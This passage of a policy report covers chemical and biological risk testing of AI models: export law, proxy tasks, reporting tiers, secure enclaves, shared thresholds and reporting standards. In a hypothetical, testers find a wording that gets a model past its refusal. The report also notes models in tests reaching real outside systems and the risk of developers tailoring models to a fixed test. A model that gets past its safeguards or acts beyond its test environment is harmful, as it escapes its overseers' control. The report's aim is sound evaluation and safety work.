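The law also limits research. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) explains that countries that have joined the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions must prevent anyone from developing or using such weapons. The treaties allow peaceful and protective research, but the report warns that researchers who study how AI helps with weapons development, or who publish the results, could unintentionally break a treaty or a national security law. This risk is greatest in laboratory uplift studies, where people carry out the work themselves.

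American export controls affect more routine work. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) explains that showing certain biological information to a foreign citizen counts as an export to that person's country, even if both people are in the United States. The Commerce Department controls information that has both civilian and military uses. It lets companies share some of this information without a licence with people from the 43 countries in the Australia Group, which works to prevent the spread of chemical and biological weapons. The State Department controls military information, and its exemptions for Canada, the UK and Australia don't cover biological agents. A first licence from either department can take a month or more, while companies want to finish testing in weeks.

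Both departments exempt information that is already public from the export rules, but a confidential test result usually doesn't qualify. Keeping a question secret for safety can therefore make it subject to those rules.

A company can wait for a licence, use only American testers or take the legal risk. It can also apply ahead of time, because both departments can issue licences that cover named people for several years. Bloomfield and colleagues want clear guidance, guaranteed response times and narrow exemptions for approved organisations that screen their staff and keep records for audit. In a letter to the White House, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer asked for general authorisations that would let companies test for these risks with vetted staff (Lehane, 2025). OpenAI's proposal would save more time, but the narrower exemptions seem worth some paperwork because they would give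 the government a record of who saw what.

The export rules also help by giving developers a reason to test their models before release. According to Just Security, the most advanced models can probably already produce controlled technical information. A developer might be responsible for an illegal export if its public model gave such information to foreign users.

### What harmless tasks can and cannot measure

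Proxy tasks avoid some of these problems. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes one that Meta built with the contractor Frontier Design Group and outside experts. The experts chose 15 low-risk organisms with properties similar to those of dangerous ones and wrote detailed procedures for working with them. They added variations for different methods and conditions, bringing the total to 60 procedures, which the team turned into 400 multiple-choice questions. In some, the model had to find a missing step.

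Proxy tasks make a test safer to run, but publishing it can still be risky. Meta put this test in its most sensitive category and kept the questions private, presumably because the choice of stand-ins reveals something about the organisms they represent.

Proxy tasks also omit some obstacles, such as the permit or cover story someone might need to buy a dangerous organism but not yeast. A model is unlikely to refuse a question about yeast, so a proxy task reveals almost nothing about safeguards, and testers have to check those separately. If a developer has filtered dangerous biology out of the training data, the model may know far more about the harmless organism than about the dangerous one, and the proxy would then overstate the risk.

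Another problem with written tests is that they measure only knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses WMDP-Chem, a public set of 408 multiple-choice chemistry questions, but cautions that a higher score does not by itself show that a model could help someone make a chemical weapon. WMDP-Chem was also the only chemistry test in Meta's assessment, which included ten sets of biology questions. The 2025 safety report had already criticized AI risk assessments for often concentrating on pandemics and overlooking chemical weapons and toxins.

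### The three reporting tiers

Testers also have to decide who can see the results. For biology, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (March 2025) proposes a general rule that testers should share information more widely only when they are highly confident that doing so will not create a hazard.

The first tier is for the public. The second is for trusted experts, who may work for government agencies, other developers, research groups or important suppliers. The third is private to the developer, the evaluator and sometimes a government agency, if they need the information to act on a risk.

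Suppose growing yeast were dangerous, and testers gave a model 200 private questions about why yeast cultures fail. The model answered 75% correctly, compared with 55% for experienced brewers. The testers spent 40 hours improving their prompts and gave the model a search tool. They also found a wording that made the model ignore its instruction not to discuss yeast.

| Part of the result | Who should see it |
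|---|---|
| The aim of the test, the type of questions and the marking method | The public |
| The scores, and how much experience the brewers had | The public |
| One sample question, without the name of the yeast strain | The public |
| The test's limits, such as the fact that nobody grew any yeast | The public |
| The model's name | Usually the public |
| A full account of who might misuse yeast and which steps they would need help with | Trusted experts |
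| A breakdown of where the model helped most, and what that means for the risk | Trusted experts |
| The prompts and the search tool | Trusted experts |
| The form of words that got past the refusal | Those who need it to fix the problem |
| The 200 questions and their answers | The developer, evaluators or security officials, if they need them |

Some of these choices depend on the results. The Frontier Model Forum would normally name a model that is already on the market, but would withhold the name if the test had exposed a weakness that could significantly increase the risk. The yeast model is on the market, and its test exposed such a weakness. It is probably sensible to publish its name and score but not mention the failed refusal until the developer has fixed it. The Forum suggests that testers could share such a weakness more widely after it is fixed or after a set time, such as 12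 months.

Experts also disagreed about the prompts and tools. Many wanted to publish them because readers need them to interpret a score, but others worried that this could help people misuse the model. The Forum's compromise is to publish the general approach and the amount of effort, which here would be 40 hours.

Some experts told the Forum that a developer should reveal more when it claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Outsiders need the evidence to check that claim, and the results of a test that found nothing dangerous contain less sensitive information. But if a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer might publish little more than the overall level of risk. This is reasonable, but the public then gets the least detail about the most worrying models. A developer that suddenly published less than usual would also be hinting that its model had crossed a threshold.

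The tiers are a useful checklist. Their main weakness is that the organisation that ran the test decides which information goes in each tier, so it may classify an embarrassing result as hazardous to avoid disclosing it.

### How to run a secret test

The simplest method is to hold the questions back and publish only the scores, as Scale did with DualChem. The UK institute has taken a similar approach since it was called the AI Safety Institute. It said then that it kept details of its methods confidential to stop anyone manipulating the tests. Withholding questions that are already written adds almost no delay. But outsiders can't verify the scores, and the questions still pass through the developer's servers.

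A secure enclave could solve the second problem. An enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer that keeps data encrypted while working on it, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. It can prove which program it is running. The developer and the tester both approve the program in advance, then the developer puts in the model and the tester puts in the questions. The developer never sees the questions, and the tester never gets a copy of the model.

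*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explains why developers want this protection. Training a leading model costs tens of millions of dollars, and anyone who stole its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, could use the model without paying to train it. Governments increasingly see such theft as a security risk too.

In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, describes a small trial it ran with staff from the UK institute and Anthropic. The institute hosted a set of biology questions, and Anthropic provided an open-source model in place of one of its own, so the trial tested the method without putting a valuable model at risk. OpenMined has since announced a test on a developer's own model in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.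 It is also working with NIST on evaluations that protect both sides.

Enclaves take time to set up, and the tester and the developer have to agree on what comes out. If only a score comes out, nobody can read the model's answers to look for mistakes. British and American testers found bugs in their own tasks in 2024 by reading the answers. If the tester gets the full answers, it can check them, but it may also learn more about the model than the developer wants. Enclaves also suit a fixed list of questions better than the back-and-forth of expert red-teaming.

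Staff need security clearances to run tests that draw on intelligence. The UK institute has about 100 employees, some from the intelligence agencies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Vetting takes time, so an institute has to hire such people well before it receives a model to test. Vetting also shrinks an already small pool of specialists, since even a leading virologist may be unable to get a clearance if she is a foreign national.

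The most sensitive tests have to take place in classified facilities, and the US centre's agreements with developers allow this. These facilities need enough computing power to run the newest models. OpenAI's Lehane wrote in October 2025 that the government's classified cloud systems had a growing shortage of the necessary chips. OpenAI had an interest in reporting a shortage because it was offering to help build new classified data centres, but a shortage would force testers to wait for access.

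Outsiders can check almost nothing about a classified test. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary government review of advanced models before release, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). The review relies on classified testing, and Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* says nobody knows whether the resulting safety standard will be public. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that other governments don't want to depend on classified American assessments. The published accounts of this review mention hacking rather than weapons, but classified testing for chemical and biological risk would also leave allies relying on American assessments they could barely check.

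### Does secrecy make the tests worse?

The case for keeping hazardous answers secret is strong, and hardly anyone in this debate wants to publish them. People disagree about how much else to keep secret. UK AISI says it can't publish the full scope of its methods and research aims because its work is too sensitive. Critics worry that such secrecy also hides bad tests.

Some evidence supports the critics. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) found no example questions in reports on three leading models from spring 2025. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 covered a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Readers couldn't tell whether the questions required simple facts or reasoning and planning, so they couldn't judge what a high score meant.

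Reed and colleagues also show what outsiders can find when they know more about a test. OpenAI reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59% on SecureBio's virology test when asked to pick one correct answer to each question. SecureBio recommends a harder version in which the model has to identify every correct answer. When SecureBio ran that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier version may have hidden real progress. People noticed because SecureBio had published its method and could run the test itself. If OpenAI had written the test and kept it private, the equal scores would probably have gone unchallenged.

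Secrecy also makes duplication more likely. For example, Meta and the US centre cannot easily compare their private biology tests. Frontier Design Group helped build Meta's tests and is one of the five companies with a NIST agreement. If NIST orders similar questions from Frontier Design Group, the company may be the only organisation that knows how much the two sets overlap, and it may not be free to tell either client.

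*STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), suggests that developers leave sensitive details out of public reports and show them to an independent reviewer, such as a government institute, which then provides a statement for the report. This works well for claims the reviewer can check by reading, such as whether the questions match the danger they are meant to measure. It works less well if the reviewer has only a few days, or has written a similar test and so may miss the same mistakes as the developer. A reviewer that sees several developers' tests could also warn them about overlap without revealing the questions.

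Evaluators can also publish their method without the content. McCaslin and colleagues and the Frontier Model Forum both recommend including one example question with the hazardous parts blacked out. The two groups have very different interests, so their agreement suggests that this is safe enough to become normal practice. SecureBio's rules for its own assessments go further, committing it to disclose which tests it ran and with what tools and settings. Developers see its reports in advance and can ask it to remove confidential business information, but SecureBio keeps control of the analysis.

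Meta's report shows how much a developer can publish without releasing the test questions. It names the private tests, explains who built them, how many questions they contain and how the team chose the subjects, and gives scores with margins of error. On the test based on 15 harmless organisms, Code World Model scored 43.6%, and the three other open-weight models that Meta tested for comparison scored between 46% and 51%. Readers can rank the models but can't tell whether 50% is good, because Meta gives no human score for that test, although including one would reveal nothing hazardous.

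These replies answer most of the criticism of private benchmarks. They are less useful for tests built on classified intelligence, where even the subject of a question may be secret. Staff from a second government who hold the right clearances are probably the only people who could realistically review those tests.

### Who secures the test environment

Testers also have to protect the computers they run tests on. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) drew on workshops and interviews with 39 experts. It found no common system for granting or withdrawing evaluators' access to models, and no standard way of managing their login details, according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*. An evaluator whose contract has ended might still be able to log in.

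A model can also act outside its test environment. In 2026 several developers disclosed that misconfigured cybersecurity tests, run with an outside partner, had reached real systems. Similarly, a model that can search the web or use laboratory software during a chem-bio test might send a hazardous question to an outside website or place a real order with a supplier.

When two organisations run a test together, each may assume that the other has blocked the test system's internet access. The contract should therefore name the organisation that must isolate the system and check that isolation before the test begins. It should also specify who monitors the test, who can stop it immediately, and who must warn the owner of any outside system that the model reaches.

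## Writing common standards for tests and reports

A contract can specify who isolates a test system, but only for the organisations that sign it. Other organisations have to negotiate the same points again and may agree on different terms. Common standards would save some of that work and make results easier to compare.

Testers can agree separately on the words they use, the level of ability that should trigger stronger safeguards, the way they run a test, and what they publish about it. Suppose two developers test whether their models help people grow yeast. Both call their test a benchmark, and both have promised extra safeguards if a model gives beginners significant help. One asks 200 open-ended questions, gives its model a search tool and publishes a full account of the method. The other asks 40 multiple-choice questions without a search tool and publishes only a percentage score.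 Although the developers share a vocabulary and a threshold, readers can't compare their scores because the test methods and published details differ.

Chem-bio testers have made the most progress on vocabulary and the wording of thresholds, where agreement also requires the least from companies. Common methods and reports would require companies to change what they do, and most of the work on these is still in drafts and proposals.

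### A shared vocabulary

The Frontier Model Forum published its list of test types in December 2024, after consulting its member companies and outside specialists in AI and biology. The list classifies each test by method and by subject. The methods are benchmarks, red-teaming and controlled studies, which include uplift studies.

The Forum also defines the four subjects. Scientific knowledge means facts and concepts. Scientific reasoning means research skills that take several steps, such as reviewing the literature or interpreting a graph. Hazardous biological knowledge is the detailed knowledge needed for a particular step towards a weapon, including the practical knowledge to fix problems. Tests of automated processes check whether a model can carry out such steps itself, rather than whether it knows how they are done. A test on any of the four subjects can also be a safeguard test if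 the model's protections are on.

For hazardous knowledge, the Forum divides the path to an attack into six stages: ideation, design, acquisition, building, release and amplification. This may be the most useful part for coordination, because two institutes that record which stage each of their tests covers can find gaps without showing each other any questions. They could see, for example, that both have tested design and neither has tested acquisition.

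The Forum's list of published work has 18 entries from 2023 and 2024. Twelve used benchmarks, six used red-teaming and six used controlled studies, with some using more than one method. The list doesn't give the subject or stage of each test, so readers can't use it to find gaps in testing. The Forum said its next step would be to match threat scenarios to its categories to find those gaps.

Other researchers have started to use the vocabulary. McCaslin and her co-authors refer readers to it in their proposed reporting standard. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) quotes the first two sentences of the Forum's definition of a benchmark.

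But they use "uplift" differently. For the Forum, an uplift study compares people who have a model with people who have other resources. Ackerman and colleagues define uplift as how far a model outperforms another information tool, such as a search engine, on a set of tasks, which testers could measure without volunteers. A model might do far better than a search engine in such a test and still give beginners little help, because they misunderstand its answers or lack the skill to follow them. Readers who see a claim that a model provides "uplift" therefore need to know whether people took part in the test.

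The Forum's categories cover only language models and biology, and the Forum expects testers to need new types of evaluation as the technology develops. Chemistry would probably need a somewhat different list of stages, with more attention to quantity.

### A threshold that six companies share

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compares the safety policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as of May 2025. It distinguishes four ways to set a threshold.

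A compute threshold would apply to any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, regardless of what it knew about yeast. A capability threshold would apply to a model that could work out why a yeast culture had died. An outcome-based threshold would depend on how much the model contributed in a specific scenario, such as a beginner producing a healthy flask of yeast at home. A risk threshold would set a numerical level for the likelihood and severity of the harm.

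Computing power is easier to measure than capability or risk, but it is a poor guide to danger. A risk threshold addresses the danger directly, but nobody can reliably estimate the risk. Most companies have chosen capability thresholds as a compromise.

The Frontier Model Forum found that the six companies had adopted nearly the same threshold. A model crosses the threshold if, compared with other available resources, it significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats. Five of the six thresholds also mentioned chemical weapons, directly or as part of a longer list of weapon types.

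A model can cross this threshold without being dangerous, because advice alone may not get someone a laboratory or the necessary materials. The Forum therefore says companies should mainly use the threshold to decide whether to assess the model further or add safeguards.

The companies agreed on the sentence but did not define several of its terms, including "significantly". Some policies use "meaningful" or "material" instead, which are no more precise. The Forum acknowledges that developers have to judge for themselves how much help is too much, and that this makes companies harder to compare.

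They also did not define "other available resources." OpenAI compared its models with the tools available in 2021, Anthropic with the online resources of 2023, and others with whatever is publicly available now. The choice of baseline can greatly change the result. Suppose 10 of 100 beginners could grow yeast with the tools of 2021, 30 can with today's public tools, and 40 can with a new model. The model adds 30 percentage points over the 2021 baseline and 10 over the current one.

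A moving baseline can also hide a large change. If six successive models each raise people's success rate by five percentage points, no single model looks important, but the total rise is 30 points. The Forum sees this as a reason to fix the baseline year. However, as public tools improve, even a mediocre new model will eventually exceed a fixed baseline while adding nothing to what people can get elsewhere. A company could report both comparisons, although recruiting a group that uses only tools from 2021 gets harder every year.

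Another open question is which users tests should consider. The companies fully agreed only that they need to measure how much models help people with little skill. Several also had thresholds for experts or state programmes, but worded them differently. This gap matters if models are more useful to trained scientists, as some specialists think.

The companies also did not settle what evidence shows that a model has crossed the threshold. The Forum says no single test is likely to be enough and that a decision should rest on several, but it remains unclear which ones to combine. The Forum suggests that benchmarks can show whether a model has hazardous knowledge or can do research by itself, and that expert red-teaming can show whether it can come up with or assess ideas. It suggests uplift studies for testing whether a model helps non-experts fix problems in a procedure.

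The shared threshold is still worth having because it gives an institute a question that matters to all six companies. One uplift study could therefore inform decisions at several of them. But an institute that reports a gain of 12 percentage points can't tell from the shared wording whether any of the six would have to act on it.

### Common methods: drafts from NIST

The US centre is trying to fill part of this gap. On 24 November 2026 it published the initial public draft of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SP 2400-801). "SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. The public can comment on the draft until 22 February 2027, so its recommendations may change.

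Uplift studies are a good subject for a common standard because researchers who run them separately make different decisions about who takes part, what the comparison group may use and how long participants have. These differences can make it impossible to combine two studies even when both are sound.

NIST had already issued two documents on benchmarks in general. At the end of January 2026 the centre released a draft, NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks for language models. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that it covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. Under the draft, evaluators should first write down what they want to measure and how they will use the results. According to the draft, automated benchmarks work best for tasks that are structured, stable over time and easy to check, and less well for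 tasks that are subjective or involve people.

That advice applies to chem-bio evaluation, even though the draft is not specifically about it. A question about why a yeast culture died may have one checkable answer, but an automated benchmark can't show whether a model's advice would get a beginner through a week in the laboratory.

The other document, NIST AI 800-3, is about statistics. It distinguishes between two kinds of accuracy, as *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (Jamison, 2026) explains. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on one fixed set of questions. Generalized accuracy is an estimate of how well it would do on all similar questions, including those nobody has written yet.

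The difference is easy to miss and can be large. Suppose a model gets 75% on 200 yeast questions. If testers repeat the test many times, they can learn its accuracy on those 200 questions almost exactly. But a developer deciding on safeguards cares about yeast questions in general, and the 200 are only a sample of them. The usual 95% margin of error for a sample is

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.06,

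or about 6 percentage points either way. For a set of 33 questions, the size of Anthropic's private set on biological weapons, the same score would have a margin of about 15 points. Repeating the test more often does not reduce that margin. Only more questions do.

For this purpose, NIST highlights generalized linear mixed models, which are closely related to the item response theory that RAND's researchers used. These models can measure uncertainty more precisely than simple averages, but only if testers specify them correctly.

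### A proposal for a common biological benchmark

Ackerman and colleagues, from the security threat advisory firms Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group, believe existing biological benchmarks contain the wrong questions, a problem that better statistics will not fix. In December 2025 they proposed a method for producing benchmarks that developers could use as a consistent standard across models. They make three arguments against the existing benchmarks.

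Their main argument is that existing benchmarks consist of many unconnected questions. A model might fail 75% of them while its correct answers to the other 25% together give complete instructions for one important task. Its low average would then hide the danger. In the yeast case, a model that can explain everything about starting a culture and nothing else may be more useful to a beginner than one that can explain a little about every stage, even if the second scores higher.

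Unconnected questions can also overlap without anyone noticing. If 10 or 20 questions depend on the same underlying piece of knowledge, a model that learns it will appear to have improved a great deal. This also affects the margin of error. Suppose the 200 yeast questions fall into 20 groups of 10, and answers within a group have a correlation of 0.5. They then contain about as much information as

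200 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 36

independent questions. The margin of error grows from 6 points to about 14.

The researchers also argue that existing tests account too little for differences between attackers. A state programme would start with a lot of expertise and ask about advanced techniques, while a small extremist group would ask much more basic questions. The researchers consider low-skilled groups more likely both to attempt an attack and to benefit from a model's help. They cite WMDP, a public benchmark with 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology, as a test that seems to focus on high-level threats.

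Finally, they point out that much of what an attacker would have to do, such as planning and avoiding detection, isn't biology. A model could help with those tasks even if its developer had removed all its dangerous biological knowledge.

The proposed hierarchy has five levels. Broad categories of activity contain elements, elements contain tasks, and each task has a list of questions that someone attempting it might ask. The lowest level is the exact prompts that testers type into a model. For growing yeast, a category might be producing the culture, an element might be starting it in a flask, and a task might be choosing the right temperature. Testers can then report a score for each task or category as well as an average.

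The pilot covers only bacterial threats, for which ten biosecurity experts helped identify 9 categories, 27 elements and 117 tasks. Seven experts and eight non-experts then wrote 2,991 questions, with at least three people working on each task. The researchers removed questions that were easy to answer without AI, unclear, duplicated or about terrorism in general, which left 1,361. They share the ordered list of tasks only with vetted users because it could serve as a plan for an attack.

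The argument about averages is strong, and other testers could act on it without adopting the rest of the proposal. Any developer could group its existing questions by task and report a score for each group, at least to a trusted reviewer. The design represents unskilled attackers less well, because the non-experts were graduate students or people of similar ability, who probably ask better questions than most beginners would. Removing the general questions about terrorism also weakens the claim to cover the non-biological parts of an attack, although the researchers kept those questions for possible use in other benchmarks.

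The researchers admit that these benchmarks have a more basic limitation because, as far as they know, nobody who designs them has ever planned or carried out a biological attack. The designers all have to reason from past cases, and a real attacker might think of something that ten experts did not.

This is a method for building a benchmark, and no group of developers or governments has adopted its results as a common test. The method could still spread through contracts. Frontier Design Group is one of NIST's five suppliers and helped build Meta's private tests, and Nemesys Insights is a subcontractor in the EU's CBRN consortium. If both firms use the same structure for all their clients, their tests will become easier to compare but will also share any mistakes in that structure.

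### A standard for reports

STREAM (ChemBio), which appeared in August 2025, covers only what developers disclose about their benchmarks. Seven of its eight authors come from the research organisations METR, SecureBio and GovAI and from Stanford University, and the eighth is independent. McCaslin and colleagues started from a checklist that one of them, Luca Righetti, had written to analyse companies' test reports. The three lead authors extended it separately, then merged their drafts.

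The team showed the result to 23 outside experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people also used a near-final version to grade two recent model reports, so that the team could rewrite any unclear criteria.

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. A report gets one point for each criterion it meets, half a point for each it partly meets and nothing for the rest. No report has to meet all 28, because some are alternatives. For example, three apply only if people grade the answers and three only if an AI model does.

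The yeast test from the section on sensitive material, for example, had 200 private questions, on which the model scored 75% and experienced brewers scored 55%. If the questions need short written answers and an automated grader marks them, 23 criteria remain.

The developer could publish this: "Our model scored 75% on an internal yeast test, above the level of experienced brewers. We conclude that it does not significantly increase risk." The table compares that statement with a longer account of the same test that the developer could publish instead. The details added in the longer account are invented.

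| Criteria that apply | Short report | Full report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3) | Gives only the subject of the test. 0 points | The concern is beginners who can't tell why a culture has died, and fixing such problems is a common obstacle for them. The developer decided in advance that a score below 55% would rule out help at a brewer's level. It prints one typical question and answer, without the strain's name. 3 points |
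| Construction, grading and scoring (6) | Gives no details. 0 points | The model answered all 200 questions, worth one point each. Two microbiologists wrote the marking guide and two others checked it. The report names the grading model, which the developer had not modified, and prints its instructions. It graded each answer five times and the middle grade counted. Its correlation with three experts was 0.8 on 40 answers. 6 points |
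| Elicitation (3) | Gives no details. 0 points | Testers used the finished model with its safeguards off, and the public version did equally well on a sample. The model refused no questions. Testers spent 40 hours on prompts and gave it a search tool. The report describes the prompts and the limits on computing. 3 points |
| Model's performance (3) | Gives 75% without explaining the figure. 0.5 points | The average over ten runs was 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of 69% to 81%. The developer chose the average because it shows typical performance. Without the search tool, the model scored 66%. 3 points |
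| Baseline (3) | Gives neither the number of brewers nor their score. 0 points | Twelve brewers with at least five years' experience, recruited through a trade association, averaged 55%, with an interval of 47% to 63%. Each was paid to answer 50 questions chosen at random, with a search engine and ten minutes per question. The developer used the average to match the model's figure. 3 points |
| Interpretation (5) | States a conclusion without connecting it to the evidence. At most 0.5 points | The result does not rule out help at a brewer's level. The developer recorded in advance that an uplift study showing no gain would change this view. It expects its next model to score above 85%. Staff had ten days to study the results before release, and one thought the questions were too easy. 5 points |

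The short report gets at most 1 point out of 23, and the full report gets all 23. Both describe the same model and test but give opposite impressions. The short report presents a score above the experts' as if it were reassuring. The full report shows that the model scored above the only threshold that could have ruled out the concern, so the developer has more work to do.

Some of the criteria address specific problems in real reports. STREAM asks which safeguards were on because they can affect scores in unexpected ways. In OpenAI's report on o1, the version with safeguards scored higher than the version without them on two chem-bio tests. Further training to make the version without safeguards more willing to answer may have made it slightly less capable. STREAM also asks about the automated grader because research shows that AI graders can recognise answers from related models and give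 them higher marks.

A developer's report has to contain everything in one document. Even if a benchmark's creators have published scores for human experts, a developer that uses the benchmark has to repeat those scores in its own report. This rule is strict, but it prevents a company from leaving readers to find an unfavourable comparison elsewhere.

McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM measures the quality of reporting, not the quality of the test or the safety of the model. A developer whose baseline came from a single brewer could still get the points for describing him and his score properly. It could even get full credit for not checking its automated grader, if it briefly explained why. Governments should therefore not treat a high STREAM score as a safety certificate, and companies should not advertise it as one.

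STREAM also leaves out red-teaming and gives only preliminary guidance on uplift studies. Many of its questions would apply to both, but a report on an uplift study should also cover details such as how researchers assigned people to groups and how many dropped out. NIST's draft on uplift addresses this kind of study.

### Standards with official backing

The EU is the strongest official source of common rules. McCaslin and colleagues describe tests of dangerous capabilities as a key component of both the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and companies' own safety policies. A company that follows the Code therefore can't treat these tests as optional, although signing it is voluntary.

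The Commission's contract with the CBRN consortium may have more effect on how people test. The contract's scenarios, thresholds, tests, standard procedure and reporting template will cover everything that the American drafts, the Forum's brief and STREAM address separately. Because the Commission can demand access to a model and fine its provider, companies would have good reason to run the same procedure before the Commission does.

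That would create a common method in practice, even if no law required companies to use it. But because the tests are for the Commission's use alone, only the Commission and its contractors would fully understand the method. Publishing the procedure and the template, but not the questions, would let British and American testers compare their own work with the method.

International standards bodies have worked at a more general level. According to Ackerman and colleagues, benchmarks have a place in the risk management frameworks of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers and NIST, all of which broadly follow the framework of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Agreement that developers should assess risk is a useful start, but chem-bio testers still have to decide details such as how many virologists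 should check a marking guide and whether 33 questions are enough.

### Could early standards do harm?

The main argument against writing standards now is that they could lock in weak methods. In 2024, the UK institute's 600 private questions would have been a reasonable choice for a common chem-bio benchmark. If governments had made them the official standard, developers might still be running them, and all strong models would get about the same result.

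Developers can also tailor their models to a fixed test. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests on its diesel cars, as a warning about misleading safety claims. Because Volkswagen cheated on an official test with a known procedure, the case is also a warning about relying too much on one standard test.

Ackerman's hierarchy offers a partial solution. The researchers asked experts for tasks that would stay much the same for at least five years, but expect testers to revise the prompts. A standard could likewise fix the list of tasks and let testers replace the questions once models can answer them. Scores from different years would then be harder to compare, so testers would need to carry some questions over from each version to the next.

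Another objection is that companies will write standards that suit themselves. The Forum's threshold is some evidence for this. The Forum's members described what their policies already had in common, and the resulting threshold restricts them very little because each company can decide what counts as significant help. Academics and government officials took part in the discussions, but the published consensus does not commit any company to a number.

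Companies may instead have left "significant" undefined because nobody has enough evidence to say whether a gain of 5 or 25 percentage points in a laboratory study should count. A number chosen in 2025 might have been little better than a guess. Larger uplift studies would help show which explanation is right. If companies still refused to define the term after several good studies, self-interest would be the more likely reason.

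STREAM has a better claim to independence, since none of its authors listed an AI developer as an employer. However, the team consulted company staff, among others, and changed or removed criteria that reviewers considered too sensitive. It also tried to avoid giving companies' safety teams much extra work. These choices may have weakened the standard, but a voluntary standard that companies found unworkable would have achieved even less.

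The case for acting early is that reports nobody can compare already cause mistakes. OpenAI reported equal scores for o1 and o3 on SecureBio's virology test, but it used an easier format than SecureBio recommends, which may have hidden real progress. STREAM requires a developer to disclose and justify any change to the scoring method that a test's designers recommend. Under that rule, readers would have known to ask about the harder version, and OpenAI could still have used either one.

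Medicine's CONSORT guidelines, which McCaslin and colleagues cite as a model, specify what researchers should report about a clinical trial, but not which treatment to study. A reporting standard like this can't easily entrench a bad method, and it makes bad methods easier to spot.

Standardising too early is therefore riskiest for test questions and numerical thresholds, and much less risky for vocabulary and reports. Governments could reasonably ask for full reports now while leaving testers free to experiment with methods. They could start with their own contracts by requiring every supplier to complete something like STREAM's three-page template for each benchmark it delivers.

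The template would be useful even for results that governments never publish. The UK institute could have completed one for each of its unpublished biology tests in 2024, removed the hazardous details and sent it to the US centre. The centre would then have known how many questions there were, who had set the human baseline and how hard the testers had tried to draw out the model's abilities, without seeing the questions.

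## Reconciling results that disagree

Two testers who had each filled in a template like STREAM's could also use it to find out why their results disagree. Suppose a government institute concludes that a model helps beginners grow yeast, and an outside evaluator concludes that it doesn't. They should compare, in this order, the model version, the safeguards, the elicitation effort, the task, the participants and baseline, the scoring, the statistical precision, and the threshold.

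Checking in this order saves work, because if the two teams tested different models, they have no reason to argue about how they marked the answers. Several differences often contribute to the gap, so after finding one, the testers should estimate how much of the gap it explains and then continue down the list.

### The model and the set-up

Testers should first compare version numbers and dates, because a developer may update a model without changing its name. If the versions differ, the results will usually differ across most subjects. Running a few dozen of the same questions on both versions should confirm that the version change caused the disagreement.

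Two differently named products can use the same model, though. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-6, which only approved organisations can use, has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, the company's main model. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3% on a test of hazardous biological knowledge and Astra 63.3%.

Safeguards seem to explain that difference. Astra refused 29.2% of the questions, and GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4%. Dividing each score by the share of questions the model didn't refuse gives about 89% for Astra and 86% for GPT-Rosalind-6. The calculation is rough because OpenAI scored the most frequent answer over 32 attempts, but it suggests that the two models would score about the same without safeguards. When safeguards cause a disagreement, the team that got the lower score will find refusals among the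 questions that earned no credit.

Differences in elicitation are harder to spot because a weak set-up produces wrong answers that look like any others. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI lowered Astra's score on one of SecureBio's biology tests from 61.6% to 59.2%. Astra had used web search during the test, while the models it was compared with had not.

For the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, Meta's team got the best results on written chem-bio questions by leaving out the system prompt, the standing instructions that usually come before a user's question. The team did not train the model further to bring out hazardous abilities, so a group that did might get a higher score.

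If the records don't explain the disagreement, the testers can swap set-ups. Suppose the model scored 75% on the institute's yeast questions and 55% on the evaluator's. The institute then runs the evaluator's questions with its own prompts and tools. If the model scores about 75%, the set-up explains the gap. If it scores about 55%, the cause is probably the questions or the marking. When the questions are too sensitive to share, the evaluator can send its prompts and tools to the institute instead, which gives the same kind of evidence.

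### The task, the people and the marking

Two tests of "help with yeast" may measure different skills. One might be a question about why a culture died, while the other might require someone to grow a new one. A sign of this is that each team can repeat its own result, but the two teams' results still don't match. The testers then have to decide which task is closer to the danger they care about.

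When two studies with human participants disagree, the testers should compare the control groups, which worked without a model, before they compare the gains. If far more people grew healthy yeast in one control group than in the other, the model had less room to improve results in the study with the stronger control group.

To check the scoring, both teams can mark the same set of answers. If their totals differ, they are using different rules. OpenAI calculated a second score for GPT-Rosalind-6 that counted every refusal as correct, on the theory that safety training might make the model refuse questions it could answer. This second score was 85.0%. OpenAI's indicative threshold for "High" capability on the test is 80%, and the model exceeded it only when refusals counted as correct.

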